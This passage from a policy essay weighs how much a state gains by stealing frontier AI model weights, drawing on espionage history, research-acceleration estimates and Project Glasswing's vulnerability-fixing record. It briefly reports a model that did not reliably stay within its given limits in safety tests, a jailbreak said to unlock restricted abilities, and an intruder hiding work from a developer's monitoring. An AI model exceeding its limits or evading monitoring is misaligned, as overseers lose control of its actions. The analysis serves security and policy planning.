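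Good intelligence didn't prevent engineering failures either. Kurchatov at first expected a Soviet bomb in 1947. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, problems with plutonium production forced the Soviets to close their first production reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By then more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, many of them looking for uranium or mining it.

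By Ord's figures, the Manhattan Project likewise spent 80 per cent of its money on the main uranium and plutonium sites and 8 per cent on scientific work. He warns that these shares understate the importance of the science, because no government could quickly find more elite scientists at any price. Even so, Gordin notes that no later country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, though they all knew that a bomb would work.

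Stolen knowledge may matter more in a dictatorship, where the ruler can order industry to move faster but may still have to wait for the research. Gordin argues that Stalin could force the industrial side of the project forward at the expense of an impoverished population, but that terror couldn't speed up the physics.

The quality of the stolen knowledge matters. The spy Klaus Fuchs passed the Soviets an American concept for a hydrogen bomb in 1948. The Soviet government set up two groups to investigate such weapons and gave his material to only one. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in 1953. This is only one case, but it suggests that stolen research can be less useful to a state than independent work by its own good scientists.

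### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

The Soviet estimates rest on historians' judgements about a single project. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates statistically what East Germany gained from spying on Western industry between 1970 and 1989. It uses a register that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck and lists the intelligence that the Stasi, the East German security service, received from its informants.

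The earlier working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains the method. The register lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with a date and keywords, which the economists used to match it to an industry. They then tested whether industries that received more information later narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They also accounted for the initial size of the gap and how much research each side was doing.

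The Stasi might have aimed its spies at industries that were about to catch up anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave slightly larger effects. They also checked the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which East German spying shouldn't have changed, and found no effect.

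In the working paper, one standard deviation more information narrowed an industry's gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. At an assumed growth rate of 2 per cent a year, that is about seven years of productivity growth, and East Germany needed two decades of constant spying to gain it.

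The effects of espionage also varied widely around the average. In the working paper, the West German lead in electronics was 416 per cent in 1989 and would have been 562 per cent without espionage. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and the industries closest to the West German level gained the most from what they received. This fits the Soviet case, where good physicists were able to use the stolen reports.

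Glitz and Meyersson find that espionage also partly replaced East Germany's own research. They cite the historian Kristie Macrakis, who argues that the programme ultimately failed because its secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs and because theft drew resources away from invention. They disagree with her overall verdict, since the measured gains were real. A state that relied on stolen AI models might similarly neglect its own laboratories, and would then be worse off if the developer shut it out.

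### Why military designs are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves time or money. Germany managed to build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but modern China was still struggling to produce fighters that could rival American ones.

Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) says the American F-22 fighter entered service 12 years before China's J-20. But a copy doesn't have to equal the best American aircraft to be useful. Aviation Week considers the J-20's stealth and sensors an advantage over older fighters, which it expects to make up most of the US Air Force's fleet until 2030. A weapons programme with a fixed aim could likewise benefit from a model that was no longer the best.

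Espionage also seems to have helped China more as its factories improved. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, expert testimony to a US congressional commission, attributed China's better weapons to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some bought and some stolen. This qualifies the claim that imitation saves nothing, but it supports the broader point that a state needs industrial capacity to use what it steals.

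### How weights differ from blueprints

Stolen model weights avoid most of the difficulty of working from stolen plans because they are the finished product. A state that steals the plans for a fighter still has to make the engines, materials and software and get them to work together, while one that steals weights has to load them onto suitable chips and write or download the software to run them. The delay between theft and use could plausibly be a month or two, compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs.

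Gilli and Gilli's argument still applies to whatever the model helps to build. A state might get an improved missile design from a stolen model on the first day, but it would still have to manufacture and test the missile like any other. The model also can't supply measurements that it was never given. Fuchs passed on data about plutonium that Soviet scientists couldn't have collected themselves, because they had no plutonium to measure. A model trained mainly on public text would provide much less of this kind of data than a spy inside the laboratory.

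Weights also lose their value much faster than most blueprints. The first Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly even though it followed an American design from 1945, four years earlier. AI Frontiers explains that even the oldest and simplest nuclear weapon makes an enormous difference to a state's position, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. With a lag of four to seven months, a four-year-old model would be far worse than models anyone could download.

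In the past, the states that gained most from theft usually had strong industries and scientists of their own. Hacking may now be an exception, because a state with few experts could use a stolen model for it almost at once. The pattern probably still holds for physical weapons, since a state would need its own scientists to check the model's suggestions and its own factories to build the weapons.

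## Why a few months may matter more once AI does AI research

A model can't do much to speed up building a plant or testing a missile, but most AI research happens on computers. A state that uses a stolen model for AI research may therefore build a better model of its own, which it would keep after everyone else had matched the stolen one. Banerjee imagines a future GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times as fast. A state that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, which he thinks would make it much easier for a lagging country to leap ahead.

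This is the strongest argument that state-proof security is gaining value. If it is right, a theft could still matter long after an equally good open-weight model appears.

### What a fivefold speed-up adds

In six months at five times the old pace, a state could do at most 30 months' worth of research. But it would have made some progress anyway, probably with help from its own models. If those models already triple its pace, it would do 18 months' worth without the theft, so the stolen model adds only 12. In general, if the stolen model multiplies the pace by m, the state's own models multiply it by n, and the head start lasts L months, the theft adds

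L(m − n)

months of research at the old pace.

| Speed-up from the state's own models | Research in six months without the theft | Extra research from a fivefold stolen model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months' worth | 24 months' worth | 4.8 months |
| 2 times | 12 months' worth | 18 months' worth | 3.6 months |
| 3 times | 18 months' worth | 12 months' worth | 2.4 months |
| 4 times | 24 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 1.2 months |

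The last column assumes that the state gets its own fivefold model in month 6. From then on, it can do 12 months' worth of research in 2.4 months, so the theft puts it 2.4 months ahead of where it would have been. As with weapons programmes, the time saved can't exceed the head start.

The developer also does 30 months' worth of research in those six months. The theft therefore stops its lead from growing by another 12 months' worth, but doesn't by itself let the state overtake it. To overtake it, the state would also need better researchers or more chips, or the developer would have to slow down. A slowdown has become a real possibility, and a state with a stolen model would be under no obligation to join it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for the industry to slow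 its work so that safety measures could catch up.

### Why the advantage can last

If a state's own models triple its research pace, it stays 2.4 months ahead of where it would have been, even after others match the stolen model. Those months are worth more if research speeds up further. In 2.4 months, the state would do 12 months' worth of research at five times the old pace and 48 months' worth at 20 times.

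Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about companies and states in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think a fairly small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in capability and power if AI progress accelerates.

However, the advantage lasts only if the state's own laboratories are its best source of new models. If the state can always download better models than its laboratories can build, being 2.4 months further along in its own research doesn't help it much. The argument therefore applies mainly to states with strong laboratories, which in practice means China and perhaps a few others later. This is true even though the state with weak laboratories had the longest head start in the earlier examples.

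### Why doubling productivity doesn't double progress

Banerjee doesn't say whether his fivefold multiplier applies to researchers' productivity or to the overall pace of progress, and the difference is large. A footnote in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy explains why. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit through better algorithms, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which requires an 81-fold improvement.

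Faster researchers don't make chip factories produce more chips. If computing power still only triples, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to contribute a factor of 27 instead of the usual 3. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must run at three times its normal pace.

Researchers may have to become much more than three times as productive to triple algorithmic progress, because they also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and his co-authors show that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's share of spending indicates how strongly research effort responds to that input. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' pay. If that share applies to research as a whole and stays constant, making researchers p times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of p. If the share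 is half, the same gain multiplies effort by the square root of p.

| Researchers' productivity | Overall pace if labour counts for a third | Overall pace if labour counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 27 times | 2.0 times | 3.1 times |

If Banerjee's multiplier refers to productivity, six months with the stolen model yield 8 to 10 months' worth of progress rather than 30. A state whose own models already triple its researchers' productivity then gains only 0.8 to 1.5 months' worth from the theft, compared with 12 in the first calculation. Nobody has tested the simple formula behind these numbers on speed-ups this large, but anyone citing a research multiplier should still specify what it multiplies.

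Some evidence of such bottlenecks comes from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people to respond. A state using a stolen model would have the same problem, and it might have fewer people who could give useful answers.

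### Chips for research

Speeding up a whole laboratory takes many copies of a model running at once. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If 24 chips can run 30 tasks at once, as the last section assumed, 30,000 agents would need 24,000 chips, costing nearly $1 billion. If the agents are idle 80 per cent of the time, about 4,800 chips might be enough. China could provide 24,000 chips, but most other states would struggle to provide even 4,800.

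The laboratory also needs chips for experiments and for training the next model. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme case in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power used for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. A state with T = 10 reaches a capability of 100 once its algorithms reach A = 10, and better algorithms then add nothing until it gets more computing power. A developer with T = 100 could keep improving until A = 100. Real AI progress probably isn't this rigid. But if better algorithms mostly pay off at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found in their small experiments, a stolen research assistant is worth much less to a state with few chips.

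An intruder with lasting access to the developer's network might avoid the problem by running its own research on the developer's chips. This seems harder than copying a file, because the intruder would have to hide large amounts of work from the developer's monitoring.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes the best-known story of such a theft. OpenBrain, a leading American company, has a model called Agent-2 that triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress. China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027, when OpenBrain's security is still well short of state-proof.

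In the scenario, China's leaders consider stealing an earlier model in 2026. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can take a weaker model immediately or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain becoming too secure. Kokotajlo and his co-authors treat a model that speeds up research as worth the wait. If real states time their thefts this way, a developer that has never had its weights stolen can't infer much about whether its next model will be stolen.

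The story shows how its authors expected states to behave, but it isn't evidence that states will behave that way. By the end of 2025 the authors had moved their forecasts for automated AI research later, and in spring 2026 they moved them earlier.

### How much AI had sped up research by late 2026

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured, Mint reports.

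These shares don't measure how much faster the research went, and Anthropic's own estimates were that the pace less than doubled. In its document on the Opus 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a later document, on Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times.

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own capability index (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that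 faster growth in training compute didn't explain this and attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae reports two of METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement to an uncomfortable degree.

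The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi says that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that progress is now several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, the point at which the company recommends stronger security across the industry.

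A twofold speed-up is much smaller than the one in Banerjee's example. Suppose a stolen model doubles the overall pace of a state's progress, and the state's own models would have raised it by half. Over six months, the theft adds three months' worth of progress at the old pace. The state gets to where it would have been anyway 1.5 months sooner. That is useful to a state close to the frontier, but it wouldn't transform the race unless progress kept accelerating.

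### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding human researchers and computing power. Better algorithms make a model more capable, and a more capable model helps find better algorithms. They measure the loop's strength by multiplying three quantities: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much research effort rises with a model's capability, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one.

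They estimate the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5. The condition is then

1 × r × 6.5 > 1

where r is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index. It holds if r is more than about 15 per cent.

Their rough estimate of r so far is 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with Claude, and a 9 per cent gain per point compounds to roughly fourfold over 16 points. The authors think fourfold is an overestimate, so r was probably below 9 per cent over that period.

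At 9 per cent, the product is about 0.6, so a burst of progress from a stolen model would lead to further improvements, each smaller than the last. Above the threshold, each improvement would be larger than the last, and even a short head start could grow into a very large advantage.

Newer reports from Anthropic's staff don't clearly change the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If "a few months" means four, and capability rose at 1.9 times Epoch's rate of 1.2 points a month, reported productivity doubled while capability rose about nine points, which is about 8 per cent a point, compounded. METR considers these informal polls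 very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the whole company's.

Cunningham and colleagues think r has been rising, so an average over almost two years may understate its current value. But the loop could also weaken. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. The agent may quickly find the easy improvements and leave the hard ones to people. The acceleration might also stay confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. That would help a state with hacking more than with a biological weapon, because a computer can test within seconds whether an exploit works.

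It may be hard to know in advance which of these will happen. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and finds that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be fast below it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out beforehand. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR later found no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

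This uncertainty is a reason to start working on security early. State-proof protection takes years to build, so a developer that waits for clear evidence of self-sustaining acceleration will probably be too late to protect the models that matter most.

### Models that only their developers can use

A thief who wants help with AI research would gain most from stealing unreleased models. The acceleration that METR measured came from internal Anthropic models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026 and hadn't released them when METR published its findings. METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku document because that document didn't include the newest of these models.

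OpenAI also seems to have used a new model internally before selling it. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in July 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart. The software developer Willison (2026) guesses that the jump began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a thief could have stolen the model in late July, more than a month before any customer could use it.

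Some models may stay internal for much longer. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. The model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given, which might also make it risky for a thief to use. But its weights still existed, and a state might have accepted that risk.

Delaying a model's release makes it more valuable to steal. In the earlier example with a six-month lag, a file stolen on release day was worth 21.6 point-months. If the thief takes the model three months before release, the effective lag is nine months and the value rises to 48.6. If the frontier is also moving twice as fast, and open-weight models still trail by the same number of months, the value rises to 97.2. That is four and a half times the value of the release-day theft, although the published lag would still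 be six months. These figures exclude whatever the state gains by using the model for research.

However, other secrets may be more valuable to steal than the weights. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Someone who broke into Anthropic's network might find that explanation in its internal documents. If the speed-up comes from Anthropic's methods as much as from its models, protecting the weights alone would leave much of its lead exposed.

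## What defenders can do before a capability spreads

Potential victims can also use the months before a capability spreads to prepare. If they prepare well, attackers who get the capability later will find fewer targets it works on, but a state that steals the model can attack before the preparations are finished. The value of state-proof security therefore depends partly on how much defenders can do in a few months. The best evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic tried to get the world's most important software fixed before other companies had models like Mythos Preview.

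### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls these months an adaptation buffer. She agrees with supporters of strict controls that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that society isn't ready to stop them. But she doesn't think any government can restrict access to a fixed capability for long, because it keeps getting cheaper. A government can realistically only delay access, and Toner wants it to use that time to build defences.

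In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. Keeping frontier models closed lengthens the buffer by delaying wide availability, and better forecasts lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

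For hacking, she suggests training the people who operate infrastructure, building defensive tools on the best available models and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these measures only as examples. Several of them don't require AI, so her argument doesn't depend on defenders having better models than attackers.

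Toner doesn't claim that this will be enough. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or the security of power grids and hospitals could prove extremely hard to overhaul. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer. And since she excludes frontier targets and loss of control, her argument doesn't show that stopping a rival state from stealing the leader's models is pointless.

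### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made a similar case and sorted the possible measures by when they take effect. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Weight security acts on the second stage by limiting who has the capability. Adaptation, in the paper's sense, acts on the last three. It is planned on the assumption that the capability will spread, much as flood defences are planned for a warmer climate.

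| Type of adaptation | What it does | Examples for an attack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes an attack harder or more costly to attempt | International justice agreements, better detection of intrusions |
| Defence | Makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed | AI-assisted cyber defence, networks for sharing information |
| Remedy | Limits the damage from a successful attack | Backup systems, rapid repair plans, compensation |

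Remedies such as backup power supplies are especially useful against an undetected thief, because they work whether the attacker used a stolen model, a downloaded one or no model at all. A software patch helps only if somebody fixed the right flaw in time.

Bernardi and colleagues give theft and leaks as one reason not to rely on restrictions alone. They point out that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

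### The case for lasting nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, as they do with uranium. Under their proposal, governments would license and track every high-end AI chip, and chips could switch themselves off if they crossed an unauthorised border. Developers would protect their weights and block dangerous requests. An international agreement would ban publishing any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

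However, they call state-proof security "implausible" and instead propose protection against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. They argue that keeping out a superpower could take years of extreme focus and would damage the companies it was meant to protect. At most US AI companies, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers, and many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send their talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

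They also think that publishing weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing those weights to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons. A leading argument for permanent nonproliferation therefore does not support SL5.

Toner answers that tracking chips can't stop someone from putting eight of them in a basement, though it may limit who can build the huge clusters that train frontier models. An earlier paper by Hendrycks and colleagues suggests a reply. Once somebody publishes instructions for a biological weapon, anyone can use them indefinitely, so a few months of preparation won't help much if the defences take years. That objection is serious, but as training costs fall, more developers each year will be able to train an expert virologist model, and a ban on publishing such models would have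 to bind all of them.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agree with Toner in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think nonproliferation can delay a capability's spread by a few months at most, and that it is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a government relied on it and neglected other defences, one discovery that made training much cheaper could leave everybody exposed at once. They acknowledge that their own proposal, building up defences, is harder to carry out. It takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government has been bad at, while the president's administration can restrict an AI company by itself.

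### What Project Glasswing found

Project Glasswing was close to a trial of Toner's idea. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 7 April 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which it didn't put on sale, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI says the project included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

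In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. By that forecast, defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

The partners quickly found many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000, of which 400 were in those two categories. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6, an older model.

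It is less clear how much of this needed Mythos. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the partners were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

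### How many flaws were fixed

The best public figures on repairs cover open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and keeps a public ledger of the results. Garrity analysed the ledger in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He updated the figures in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

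| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Recorded as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 75 (serious flaws only) | 0.3% |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

Between September and November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 possible flaws and recorded 15 more fixes.

These shares make the project look worse than it was, because nobody had checked most of the possible flaws and so their maintainers couldn't have fixed them yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the November figures. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 5,100 flaws, not counting duplicates and withdrawn reports, and the 217 fixes are 4.3 per cent of those.

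The ledger probably misses some repairs too. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and flaws usually have a fix by the time they are catalogued. The ledger also appears to omit most of partners' repairs to their own code, since Mozilla's 271 fixes to one version of Firefox exceed the ledger's total.

Even so, most of the flaws reported to volunteers seem to have stayed open for months. Writing the fixes doesn't explain the delay, since a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic. By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. A single flaw can therefore be found, patched and made public in about two months, well within a lag of four to seven months.

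The delay comes from the backlog of possible flaws waiting to be reviewed and fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of some 29,000. If that took the six months since the launch, the other 23,000 would take almost two more years at the same rate. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Anthropic then offered maintainers a tool for scanning their own projects, which leaves them to check the findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 25 he assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so other projects probably have more serious flaws left to find, but their volunteers would still have to read the false reports.

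Companies do much better at patching their own code. Anthropic says customers used its publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had staff to do the work and didn't have to go through outside volunteers.

Some security experts are skeptical of Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold them, since attackers could use a description of an unpatched flaw, but this makes its claims hard to check.

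Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which VulnCheck also takes as evidence against the alarm over Mythos. The number may be low because the flaws weren't much use to attackers, but it could also be low because defenders fixed them in time or because some attacks went unnoticed.

### How long the Mythos buffer lasted

Epoch AI estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing partners was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. The gap between them was therefore worth four or five months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic's lead had earlier seemed to end within weeks, because GPT-5.5's score on AISI's expert hacking tasks was within the margin of error of Mythos Preview's, according to The Decoder. But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, saved before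 Anthropic finished training it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports this. The newer Mythos Preview completed the simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. It also completed another network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

OpenAI still caught up sooner than Anthropic's forecast might suggest. Within about three months of the launch, it released GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on the browser-exploit test ExploitBench, according to the trade publication SC Media. The forecast hadn't failed, because it was about "many" companies and OpenAI is only one. OpenAI also reserved the strongest defensive features for vetted customers, so GPT-5.6 didn't end the buffer against criminals as an equally good open-weight model would have.

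Open-weight models took longer to catch up at building exploits. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at this. At best, GLM-5.3 roughly matched it by October, so defenders seem to have had at least six months before anyone could download a model that built exploits comparably well.

Defenders had much less time, or none, in which only Mythos could find the flaws, because cheaper models were already good at finding them. But defenders could also have used those cheaper models to start looking before April. They don't have to wait for a restricted model to begin checking a power company's software.

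### The US restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for public use. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

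The government was concerned about a jailbreak that was said to give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) that the jailbreak came from a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that holding every developer to this standard would almost stop new releases.

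In late June, the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security and to report malicious use of its models, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The department kept the right to reimpose licensing.

An 18-day ban can lengthen a buffer by at most 18 days. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, this ban may not have lengthened it at all. It also delayed defenders. The US cybersecurity agency CISA began scanning government systems with Mythos shortly after the ban ended, according to SC Media, citing Reuters. The ban applied only to people who used the models lawfully, so a state that had copied the weights could have kept using them throughout.

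### What a theft does to the buffer

A theft shortens the buffer against whoever gets the file, so its effect depends on what the thief does with it.

| What happens to the weights | Buffer against the thief's state | Buffer against criminals and terrorists |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals them | Lasts until the state has an alternative | Lasts until an open-weight model catches up |
| A state steals them and keeps them secret | Ends when the state can run the model | Unchanged |
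| A state shares them with a few allied groups | Ends when the state can run the model | Ends for those groups |
| Someone leaks them to the public | Ends | Ends for anyone with enough chips |

A state would probably keep a stolen model secret, so the people it might attack would have no warning. When a company publishes a powerful model, a hospital or ministry can see that and fix its security weaknesses faster. After a secret theft, it may think it has five months left to fix them when the state already has the model.

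Suppose a new model can find 600 serious flaws in a country's networks, and defenders who have it from the first day fix them at a steady rate over six months. An equally good open-weight model appears in month 6, when they have just finished. A state that has a stolen copy working in month 1 finds 500 flaws still open. One way to measure its opportunity is in flaw-months (one flaw open for one month). The number of open flaws falls steadily from 500 to zero over five months, so the state gets 500 × 5 / 2 = 1,250 flaw-months.

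| Time to fix all 600 flaws | Stolen model usable from | Flaws open at that point | Thief's opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 1 | 500 | 1,250 flaw-months |
| 3 months | Month 1 | 400 | 400 flaw-months |
| 6 months | Month 3 | 300 | 450 flaw-months |
| 3 months | Month 3 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, delaying the thief by two months helps almost as much as doubling the speed of repairs, and doing both leaves the thief no targets. Security that only slows a state down can therefore deny it some targets permanently, if someone fixes them in the meantime.

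If defenders fix few flaws, most of this benefit disappears. With only 4 per cent repaired after six months, 576 of the 600 flaws would still be open when the state could download an equally good model. Preventing the theft would have delayed the state's attacks without stopping many of them. Better weight security would have given the open-source projects time that they lacked the people to use. Paying for more people to check reports and write fixes might protect these projects better than spending the same money on guarding one company's weights, at least until the backlog shrinks.

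A thief inside Anthropic's network might also find unpublished reports of flaws, which could be more useful than the weights. By November the company had listed only 7,349 of the 37,966 possible flaws it had found on the public ledger, so it presumably held reports on some 30,000 others. Many would be duplicates or mistakes, but a state that stole the reports could start working on the real flaws at once, without needing chips to run a model or months to find them. Project Glasswing therefore helped defenders but also gave Anthropic more to protect.

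### Why biological defences take longer

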